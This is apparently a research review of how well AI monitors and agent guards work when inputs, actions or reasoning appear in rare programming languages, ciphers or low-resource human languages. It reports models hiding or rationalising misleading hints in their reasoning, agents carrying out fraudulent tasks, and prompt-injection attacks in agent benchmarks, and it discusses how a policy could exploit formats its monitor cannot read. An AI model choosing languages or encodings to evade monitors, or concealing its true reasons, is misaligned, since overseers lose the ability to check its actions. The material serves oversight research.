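The benchmarks in the broadest comparison, by Zhu and colleagues, contain text, images, video and audio but no PDFs, spreadsheets or presentations, so none of the 23 models has a score for those file types. The models' text and image scores are a poor substitute because those tests start after parsing and extraction, so they provide an estimate of r but not of s.

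### How well models work in rare formats

To exploit a format that its monitor cannot read, a policy must be able to work in that format itself. Several capability benchmarks are relevant to whether policies can do this, but none tests a monitor.

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and asked five leading models to solve them in five deliberately strange programming languages. One language has only eight commands, and programs in another read like the script of a play. GitHub has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many Python projects as projects in these languages. Leading models score 85% to 95% on standard coding tests, and the best of them solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five strange languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with up to five attempts and error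 messages after each failure.

Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. In the three rarest languages, at least 70% of GPT-5.4's failed programs were not valid code. In the other two, its programs were usually valid but often gave wrong results.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). The agents could save files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. The table compares the share of problems GPT-5.4 solved in each set-up with the results for the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5.

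| Language | GPT-5.4, one reply | GPT-5.4, up to five attempts | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

In March, the best agent score on EsoLang-Bench's website was 13.8%, in Brainfuck. The later experiment used a different set-up, so the rise to 98.8% is not all due to better models. But the earlier scores clearly underestimate what a model can do with tools and time.

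The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the two hardest languages, rather than writing it directly, and then tested the result. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Explaining the strategy to weaker agents made little difference. Giving them a library of ready-made Python code raised GPT-5.4 mini's total from 5 to 53, but raised that of the still weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7.

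Such differences are hard to see in ordinary tests. The six agents scored within seven points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems, but their averages across the four rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. A cheaper monitor that nearly matches the policy on ordinary code could therefore perform much worse than the policy in an unfamiliar format. Even if the policy and the monitor were copies of the same model, their performance could differ widely if the policy had tools and the monitor had to give a verdict in one reply.

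These experiments measure writing, but a monitor mainly has to read. Tests with rare human languages show that reading can be easier. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models unseen problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Small models from the ten best teams were at their best when translating from Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, into English, but none of them got a single translation into Komnzo exactly right. Larger models followed this pattern less consistently.

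The same contest shows how quickly the best models have improved. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (yongzx, 2025) concluded that the model could not. A year later, the olympiad's jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 79.5 points, well above the 70 needed for gold, and gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 60.5, enough for silver. The best answers from four mid-sized open models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters where their names state a size, earned 20.3 points together. The leading competition entry, a 14-billion-parameter model limited to 30 minutes on one modest chip, earned 5.9, and many guard classifiers are smaller than that model.

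Models may do well on such problems partly because they have already learned something about the language. To remove this advantage, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled the languages in 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems for *LINGOLY-TOO*, keeping the patterns a solver needs. For example, the vowel in a Turkish suffix depends on the vowel before it, so they kept related vowels together when swapping letters. The resulting dataset has 6,995 question-answer pairs, including the original versions.

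The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems, but the top score on the respelled ones was 0.48, by GPT-5. It scored 0.81 on the easiest respelled problems and less than 0.31 on the hardest. In a trial with 172 people, respelling reduced scores by 5.7%, so some of the models' decline may come from the unfamiliar spelling. Sánchez and colleagues tried a milder change, removing the names of the languages and other background information. Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell by three points, which could be due to chance.

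### Encoded text

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can decode text without being told the rule. It encoded 262 short English texts in nine ways, which gave 2,358 problems. The model received three pairs of original and encoded text, then had to decode a new example with every character correct.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 45.1% of the texts, OpenAI's o1 decoded 40.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 decoded 25.9%. Four of the five open chat models scored below 1%. Results depended heavily on the encoding, with Claude's ranging from 1.9% to 83.2%. The benchmark requires a perfect answer, which makes it stricter than monitoring, since a monitor might recognise a harmful request from a partly decoded sentence.

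All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. CipherBank's online leaderboard ranks 16 models, as many as the paper's results table, so there is no direct measure of the newest ones. A related test suggests that they would do much better. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures whether agents can break cryptographic schemes. It has 191 tasks in six families, according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026). Five recent models found working attacks on 65% to 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical attack. The agents had two attempts at each task, whereas CipherBank's models had to infer a rule from three examples.

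Models can also recover some meaning without explicitly decoding the text. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the tokens in a task's examples with unrelated ones. In one version, each token had its own fixed replacement, so a solver could in principle reverse the change. The other version was irreversible. Six models did better on the reversible version across four datasets, and their internal activations showed signs of decoding. But the advantage was small, so a monitor that relied on this ability alone would probably miss a lot.

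### What it takes to recover the content

An encoding may have no fluent readers, but once someone has identified it, a short program can often restore the original text exactly. The operator can check the result by encoding it again and comparing that with the text the monitor received. With a low-resource language such as Yoruba, the operator can hire a speaker to check the monitor's verdicts, but any program that translates the language into English may make errors.

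Converting an unusual format to plain text works only if no information is lost. A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, and a blurred scan may not contain enough detail to recover the words. Code in a rare programming language is different because the obstacle is understanding what the program does. The operator may be able to run it in an isolated environment and observe the result.

The monitor also has to recognise the format before anything can convert it. *Rashid* (2026) tested whether a model could identify the language of encoded text, work out the encoding and restore the original. When the underlying language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. It often identified Polish correctly, but its reconstructions were still close to random. For every language, the reconstructions scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely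 a text's wording matches a reference. A monitor that can decode English text may therefore still fail when both the language and the encoding are unfamiliar.

A monitor can also treat the unusual format itself as suspicious, but this causes false alarms. According to an Anthropic help page quoted in Invent with Python (2026), encoded data can trigger Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters by mistake. The page's examples include the identifiers that version-control software assigns to saved changes in code. Programmers use these identifiers every day, so a monitor that flagged every such string would interrupt a lot of harmless work by coding agents.

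## How monitors of agents' actions respond to a change of language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested how much the language of a user's request affects an agent guard's verdict. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 labelled steps from 589 recorded agent runs in simulated banking, workplace chat, travel and office settings. The runs come from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions hidden by an attacker in the emails, files or web pages the agents read. An unsafe step might be a transfer to the attacker's account.

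All these steps come from only 58 user instructions. The researchers translated only these instructions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They tested 19 guards: 14 general language models with a common English prompt, a variant of one of them that never receives the user's request, and four models that other teams trained to judge agents. As controls, they used six English rewordings of each instruction, including a terse version, a polite one and one with typing errors. They also used a placebo that changed only the spacing.

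Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the translations, and two other models checked them. The researchers read German and Turkish, but not Swahili or Amharic. They corrected four of the 58 Amharic instructions after translating them back into English revealed errors, such as "highest-rated" becoming "highly rated". Any similar error that remains would look like an effect of language.

Both researchers work for a security company that makes software that checks agents' actions before they run. According to Kontext (2026), the software blocks actions that match fixed rules, so the company could benefit from evidence that guards based on language models are unreliable. However, none of the 19 guards is the company's product, and the researchers released their translations and all 489,000 verdicts for others to check.

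### Separating language from noise

Some guards change their verdicts even when nothing meaningful has changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reversed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing of the instruction was different. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore subtract this noise from the effect of translation:

placebo-adjusted flip rate = share of verdicts that change after translation − share that change after the placebo

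TS-Guard, one of the purpose-built guards, changed 9.3% of its 1,220 verdicts (about 113) when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% (about 55) under the placebo. The placebo-adjusted flip rate is therefore 4.8 percentage points, or about 58 verdicts, so roughly half of the changes would probably have happened without translation.

The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it measures instability rather than harm. With Turkish requests, TS-Guard blocked about 24 more safe steps and missed about 11 more unsafe ones. The rest of the 113 changes cancelled each other out in the totals.

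English rewordings had less effect than translation on every guard that reacted noticeably to either. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general model's flip rate was more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. But one style, the polite, wordy version of the requests, lowered the false positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points (about 42 safe steps), almost as much as the biggest increase that translation caused in any guard. Recall was steadier, and only one rewording significantly reduced it, by 1.3 points in one guard.

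### Guard size and type of error

The table gives results for ten of the guards. The last two columns show the change in percentage points for requests in Turkish and in Amharic, and a dash marks a missing test.

| Guard | Recall in English | False positive rate in English | Change in recall | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
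| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 7.2% | −0.4 / – | +0.5 / – |
| **Open general models** | | | | |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | +0.3 / +1.7 | +4.1 / +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 35.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.9 / +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 30.3% | 0.0 / 0.0 | +2.0 / +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | −4.3 / −7.4 | −0.6 / −1.4 |
| **Purpose-built guards** | | | | |
| Safiron 8B | 41.2% | 18.3% | −3.4 / −3.1 | +0.2 / −0.6 |
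| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | 7.1% | −3.1 / +0.3 | +2.8 / +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 91.8% | 43.8% | −1.4 / +1.7 | −3.8 / −3.8 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 100% | 67.2% | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.2 / +1.5 |

Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest loss of recall, 7.4 points with Amharic requests, and missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps. Nemotron 3.5 30B had the largest rise in false positives, 5.0 points, also with Amharic requests, and blocked about 43 more of the 868 safe steps.

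Both guards already made far more errors than this in English. Nemotron Nano 9B missed about 162 unsafe steps, and Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked about 293 safe ones. So an operator would gain much more from choosing a better guard than from removing the effect of language on either of these. But an operator who tested only in English would not see the extra misses or the extra false alarms.

The type of error tends to depend on the size of the guard. The error rates of the three frontier models changed by about a point at most. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters lost no recall in any language, and their larger changes were all increases in how many safe steps they blocked. Every statistically significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The pattern has exceptions, though. Qwen 3.8 27B hardly changed, and TS-Guard, with only 7.6 billion parameters,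 blocked more safe steps in three of the five languages.

The guards that lost recall had also all caught less than 90% of the unsafe steps in English, whereas every guard with at least 12 billion parameters caught more. A guard that blocks all the unsafe steps and a third of the safe ones may score many unsafe steps so far above its threshold that a small drop would not change its verdicts, while one that catches only half of the unsafe steps probably has more cases near the threshold. AgentDoG has just 4 billion parameters, but it flagged every unsafe step in every language, along with two thirds of the safe ones in English. With so few guards, it's hard to tell whether small size or low recall in English makes a guard miss more after translation.

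The frontier result also covers fewer languages than the others. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on Swahili and Amharic, but not the other two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2.

Verdicts were generally less stable in languages with less data. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the average placebo-adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Five of the nine are general models, and one of those, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, accounts for about half of the group's Amharic average. The other four still changed about twice as many verdicts in Amharic as in French, after subtracting the placebo rate.

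Even where more verdicts changed, they did not always shift consistently towards blocking or allowing. In Swahili, some guards blocked more safe steps and others fewer. Blocking increased most clearly in Amharic, the only one of the five languages not written in the Latin alphabet, so the script may be partly responsible.

### Guards built for the task

When the language changed, models trained to judge agents changed their verdicts more on average than general models did. Their placebo-adjusted flip rate averaged 2.5 points in French and 6.3 in Swahili and Amharic. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo.

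ShieldAgent blocked 44% of safe steps when requests were in English. With German requests, this fell by 7.6 points, or about 66 steps, without a significant loss of recall. Safiron, by contrast, lost about 3 points of recall in Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

On average, translation affected purpose-built guards more than general models of the same size. Demirkiran and Ernstberger go further and conclude that it affected the guards more than any of these general models. However, across all five languages, the general model Nemotron 3 Nano 4B had a placebo-adjusted flip rate of 3.9 points, higher than TS-Guard's 3.4 or Safiron's 2.9. The researchers suggest that the difference between the groups comes from the English data, prompts and benchmarks behind the purpose-built guards, but they did not retrain any guard to test this explanation.

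Three of the four guards (all but TS-Guard) judge the whole run up to the proposed action, but the labels apply to single steps. If a guard keeps flagging a run after an unsafe step, each safe step that follows may count as a false positive. This makes these three guards' error rates hard to compare with those of other guards, but it doesn't affect the flip rates, which compare each guard with itself.

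### A few instructions with large effects

Even when the average change is small, a monitor can go from allowing most of an agent's steps to blocking most of them for one user. One of the 58 instructions asks for the highest-rated hotel in Paris. TS-Guard blocked 3 of the 26 resulting steps (12%) when the instruction was in English and 24 (92%) when it was in Turkish, enough to make the agent nearly useless for the task. This instruction accounts for almost a fifth of all the verdicts that TS-Guard changed in Turkish.

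Long requests that list several tasks to do in order caused similar jumps in several guards. On one such request, Gemma 4 26B blocked 62% of 69 steps in English and 97% in Turkish. Blocking rates can also fall. TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps for a request about a Facebook security code in English, but only 33% in Swahili.

This concentration makes the results less certain than the number of steps suggests. The researchers acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow, because they calculated them by resampling the 589 runs but changed only 58 instructions. They found a significant shift in at least one error rate in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language, where chance alone would produce seven or eight. Language therefore very likely has some effect, but its size for any one guard could be quite different with another set of instructions.

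### A guard that did not need the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard, and translation changed none of its verdicts. Removing the user's request also changed none of its verdicts in 3,660 comparisons on the original wording, which covered each step three times. Its verdicts on these steps therefore did not depend on the request in any language, so their stability under translation is not evidence that Gemini understands Amharic requests well.

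The recordings seem to contain enough information besides the request to identify the attacks. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's earlier notes and actions include most of the important words of the request, in English. A guard can also look for signs of an attack in the emails and web pages the agent has opened. LinguaGuardBench therefore provides little evidence of how Gemini would do when only the request shows whether an action is legitimate.

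Those English notes may also have caused some of the changes in other guards. After subtracting the placebo, TS-Guard changed 4.1% of its verdicts on steps where the notes repeated the request and 2.4% on the rest. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that it reacted to the mismatch between a translated request and an English restatement. AgentDoG showed the opposite pattern, at 2.4% and 7.2%, which could mean that it treated an unfamiliar language as suspicious when the notes did not restate the request. The researchers had predicted more changes where the notes did not repeat the request, so they proposed the mismatch explanation only after seeing the results.

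### Other languages in the monitor's input

The language can change in a monitor's own instructions as well as in the user's request. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) varied the language of the judge's instructions while keeping the work of several coding agents fixed. The judge, GPT-4o, had to decide whether the agents had met the requirements of 20 software tasks. When both its instructions and the requirements were in Hindi, it judged that the agents had met 42.8% of the requirements. When only the instructions were switched to English, the figure fell to 23.2%. In Arabic, the same switch moved the figure only from 23.7% to 24.1%.

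These judges assessed whether code met its specification, not whether an action was safe, and a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The Hindi result is still relevant to agent guards because they normally combine an English prompt with a request in another language. It suggests that operators should test this combination, since a model that works well entirely in Hindi may behave differently when the languages are mixed.

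An attacker's hidden instruction can also be in another language. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a monitor that checks not the text but the agent's tool calls for suspicious ones, such as an attempt to use a fake tool that no legitimate task requires. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, the monitor raised an alarm in 45.3% of attacks in English and 34.4% in Kurdish. With DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 26.6% and 24.7%. One text-based classifier wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless English inputs and 97.5% of harmless Kurdish ones.

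The alarm rates include attacks that the agent ignored, so part of the difference may be because GPT-4o mini obeyed fewer of the Kurdish instructions. Rassul and Rashid describe the gap as at most 6.4 points, but their rates for GPT-4o mini differ by 10.9 points. Watching actions therefore seems to reduce the dependence on language but not remove it. This monitoring also can't detect harm that an agent does using only permitted actions.

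### Agents that work in another language

LinguaGuardBench holds the agent's behaviour constant, which isolates the effect of changing the request but leaves out much of what would happen in practice. The agent's reasoning and outputs are always in English. None of the recorded agents is trying to avoid detection, so the results do not show what would happen if an agent chose its language to evade the monitor.

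Agents' steps vary with the language of the task. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared their sequences of tool calls. It divided the similarity between languages by the similarity between two runs in the same language, so a score of 100% would mean that changing the language made no more difference than rerunning the task. With randomness in the models' output switched off, four larger models scored between 71% and 73%. These scores probably overstate the similarity, because even unrelated sequences agree more than half the time by chance.

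In that experiment, the models only wrote down the names of tools, and no software carried out the calls. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that three frontier agents working in a simulated environment used a larger share of their tool calls to look for information, and a smaller share to change something, when the language was not English. A guard would therefore face a different mix of actions as well as a request in another language.

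The language of a request can also change the content of an agent's action. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that choose the right tool but copy values from a Chinese or Hindi request into a field that expects English. A guard would then have to interpret those values as part of the action, whereas every action in LinguaGuardBench was recorded with an English request.

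One part of the design may be fairly realistic, because many agents may continue to reason in English when the user writes in another language. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 99% of the characters in their agents' reasoning were basic Latin letters and symbols, even when the task was in Hindi script.

The closest test of monitors on agents working in other languages comes from the network of AI safety institutes that also ran the joint test of refusals. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, Farsi, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Two judge models assessed each complete run, including the reasoning, tool calls and final reply, and human annotators assessed the same runs.

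The larger judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, so they would have marked some harmful runs as safe, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In one case, the agents carried out a fraudulent request in both English and Telugu, but the smaller judge marked only the English run as unsafe.

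The Canadian team looked for runs that humans graded the same in English and Farsi but a judge graded differently. It found them in 5% of cases for the larger judge and 15% for the smaller one, whose developer claims support only for English. This comparison comes closer to isolating the judge's own sensitivity to language, but the agents still acted differently in the English and Farsi runs.

Weaker agents may also have produced runs that were harder to judge. On fraud tasks, one agent partly completed the harmful task in 36% of its Telugu runs, compared with 14% in English. The humans counted partial completion as unsafe, but the judges sometimes accepted it if the agent had stopped to ask for more information. Some of the extra disagreement in Telugu could therefore come from the agent struggling to finish the task rather than the judge struggling to read Telugu. Translating the reasoning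 and outputs of a fixed set of runs, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did with requests, would separate these two causes.

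## Whether written reasoning can be monitored in other languages

The judges in the AI safety institutes' agent test also read the agents' reasoning, which can be the most useful part of a monitor's input. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors given only a model's chain of thought did much better than those given only its actions and final answer.

Reasoning in another language is useful to a monitor only if it is legible, meaning that the monitor can read it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. A model could write its true reasons in Yoruba for a monitor that reads only English, or write fluent English that leaves out the true reason. Guan and colleagues argue, however, that the reasoning need not be completely faithful, as long as it contains enough to predict what matters, such as whether an action is harmful.

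### Which language models reason in

Many models reason in English even when the question is in another language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open models maths and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to think in. On problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language only 46% of the time. It almost always thought in English when told to use French, and mostly in Chinese when told to use Japanese.

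When the researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, the model kept to that language 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On much easier school maths, its accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, so the effect on accuracy seems to depend on how much reasoning a problem needs.

A model can struggle with a Swahili question both because it has trouble understanding the question and because it has trouble reasoning in Swahili. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated these difficulties by having models answer the same questions with reasoning in English and with reasoning in the question's language. The table shows how accurately an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they had trained on 20,000 English reasoning examples, answered 500 maths problems.

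| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

The model understood Telugu questions almost as well as English ones but could hardly reason in Telugu. In Swahili, weaker comprehension lowered its score by 23 points, and reasoning in the language lowered it by another 50. In a separate test on AIME problems, having a 32-billion-parameter model reason in nine other languages instead of English reduced its accuracy by 28.8% on average. Accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every model size tested.

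Reasoning outside English also went wrong in ways that affect legibility. Output problems such as endless repetition made up 0.7% of a 70-billion-parameter model's errors when it reasoned in English, and 11.3% when it reasoned in the question's language. A monitor would struggle with such text even if it could process the language well.

Training can reduce the accuracy a model loses by reasoning in a language other than English. Barua and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on just 1,000 reasoning examples translated into Telugu, and it scored 15.3% on Telugu AIME problems, compared with 3.3% after the English training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model trained to reason entirely in Japanese, which stayed competitive with English-reasoning models on most benchmarks but fell short on several.

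The effect on accuracy also varies between models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. Having to reason in Swahili lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 48% to 24%, but a 70-billion-parameter R1 model only fell from 63% to 62%. Having to reason in Bengali raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 51% to 65%. All these models are well behind today's best, which may lose less accuracy.

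For now, models often reason in English even when the request is in Swahili, which helps a monitor that reads English best. However, the person who made the request may be unable to check that reasoning. Moving it into Swahili would help the user, but it would reduce accuracy and might make monitoring harder.

### Mixed languages after reinforcement learning

Some models switch languages partway through their reasoning. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training stage that rewards a model whenever its final answer to a problem passes an automatic check. They counted how often related models mixed Chinese and English when solving maths problems written in Chinese.

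| Model | Training so far | Problems with mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Plus example answers and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Plus reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | A later version, also with such rewards | 29.2% |

Such rewards depend on the answer and don't constrain the reasoning. Li and colleagues examined successive versions of another model during this kind of training and found that language mixing increased over time. Attempts that mixed languages were correct more often, so the training reinforced them. One reason for the mixing may be precision. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, where the usual Chinese terms are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. It also tended to switch languages completely when it was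 stuck, and often still didn't find the solution.

Preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on the Chinese problems lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points. But the same restriction improved its results on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, so mixing languages usually helps, but not always. *x1* (2026) also links more mixing to better results, but the differences are below one percentage point.

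Developers can discourage language mixing by rewarding consistent language during training. DeepSeek did this with R1 and found that it reduced performance, according to Li and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' own test, R1 mixed languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, while an earlier version without the reward did so on only 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek had described. Li and colleagues suspect that their settings for generating text caused the discrepancy.

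Li and colleagues studied only Chinese and English. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, covered 15 languages and found that mixing was most common when the prompt was in a language other than Chinese or English. Given Arabic prompts, a 70-billion-parameter R1 model reasoned in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Models mixed languages more on harder problems, but their final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt, so a monitor that reads only answers would miss most of the switching.

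Models mostly switched into English or Chinese, which they reason best in and monitors tend to read well, so the switching doesn't look like an attempt to hide anything. When Wang and colleagues made models reason in Latin script about Hindi questions, accuracy was 44% to 115% higher than with unrestricted reasoning. The same training pressure could in principle favour a less legible mixture if that mixture produced more correct answers.

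### A score for legibility

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a legibility score that treats an unexpected change of language as a failure. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4. It gives 4 if the user could follow all the reasoning and all of it is in the language of the prompt, and 0 if the text is unintelligible or in a different language. A separate completeness score measures whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer.

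Emmons and colleagues give the example of an English question about the longest side of a right-angled triangle. A correct explanation in German gets 4 for completeness but 0 for legibility. English reasoning in response to a Chinese prompt would also get 0 for legibility. They assume that the first person to check the reasoning is the user who wrote the prompt, and they consider an unexpected switch of language an anomaly that a monitor should flag. Their treatment of mixed text is less clear, because they explain the rule as giving 0 for any switch, but their grading instructions give a mixture of languages 1 or 2.

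Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum legibility score on difficult tasks. The tasks came from benchmarks written mainly in English, so the scores are little evidence of legibility in other languages. The scores also cover only correctly solved tasks, and this restriction would exclude much of the reasoning in a language such as Swahili.

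The score can differ from what a particular monitor can read. The table applies it to a monitor that reads only English.

| Language of the request | Language of the reasoning | Legibility score | Can the monitor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 4 | Yes |
| English | German | 0 | No |
| Swahili | English | 0 | Yes |
| Swahili | Swahili | 4 | No |

Emmons and colleagues describe legibility to a human as a lower bound on monitorability in general, presumably because an AI monitor may be able to read text that the user cannot. That bound fails in the last row, where the user reads the language better than the monitor does. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not suit models that reason mainly in a language other than the task's, which Qi and colleagues found to be common outside English. To find out whether a monitor works, an operator would need to test it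 on the languages in which the policy reasons.

### Hints that the reasoning conceals

Faithfulness is harder to measure than legibility because researchers cannot directly observe everything that determines a model's answer. They can, however, introduce a known cause by adding a misleading hint to a question. They then select the cases where the model gives the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning identifies the hint as the cause.

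In *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of 16 models in 13 languages disclosed the influence of hints. A simple hint named a wrong option directly. A complex one told the model to calculate the answer's letter from a formula whose quantities were not defined. When models gave the hinted answer, their reasoning hid, distorted or rationalised the hint's influence in 95.9% of cases on average.

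Unless English was a clear exception, the study by Onyame and colleagues shows a general failure to disclose this kind of hint much more than an effect of language. The average is 95.9%, so no language can be more than 4.1 points worse than average, and they describe most combinations of model and language as close to the maximum. They nevertheless present the result as evidence that monitoring breaks down across languages, with the worst failures in low-resource ones.

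Failure rates in other English tests are not always so high. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often open models acknowledged hints that had influenced them. The rates ranged from 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, to 79.4%, for hints that involved unethically obtained information. The models therefore did not acknowledge between about 21% and 65% of such hints. Language could explain the gap between these figures and 95.9%, but the two studies also used different hints, models and grading rules.

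The grading rule matters because reasoning that mentions the hint can still count as unfaithful. In one example, Qwen3 32B worked through a chemistry question and correctly chose A. It then applied the formula with made-up values that produced C, the hinted answer. Onyame and colleagues attribute about two thirds of failures to invented procedures like this one. The reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but a monitor that could read it would have good reason to be suspicious.

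In another example, gpt-oss-120b dismissed the hint as nonsense in its reasoning and settled on A, but its final reply gave C. A monitor that saw only the reasoning could not have predicted this, but one that also saw the reply could have spotted the contradiction. The 95.9% figure is therefore not the share of cases a monitor would miss.

Other evidence from inside the models is more worrying for anyone monitoring their reasoning. Onyame and colleagues found that models often assigned a high probability to the hinted answer within the first 15% of the text they generated. Much of the reasoning after that point may have justified a choice the model had already made.

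How well a monitor works also depends on which text it receives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning of 12 open models with their visible replies in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The two differed in faithfulness in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. An operator cannot assume that results for the full reasoning apply to a monitor that reads only the reply or a summary of the reasoning.

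### How far answers depend on the reasoning

Researchers can also alter a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. If the model keeps its answer when the reasoning no longer makes sense, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), Resck, Sun and colleagues used this method on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. About half tested knowledge, mostly of medicine and religion, and the rest tested mathematical or logical reasoning.

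Their main measure is the fall in the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its original answer:

Δlog p = log z − log z′

Here z is the probability with the original reasoning, and z′ is the probability after the change. The values below are invented.

| | z | z′ | z − z′ | Δlog p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answer | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Yoruba answer 1 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
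| Yoruba answer 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The English answer barely depends on the altered text. Both Yoruba answers become a third as likely, so they get the same Δlog p, although the absolute drop in probability is smaller for the answer that started out less certain. Measuring proportional change matters because models are generally less certain of their answers in low-resource languages.

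Resck and colleagues altered the reasoning in four ways. For each, they estimated how Δlog p changes when the amount of text available in a language increases tenfold. A negative estimate means models rely more on their reasoning in languages with less text.

| Change to the reasoning | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | +0.08 |
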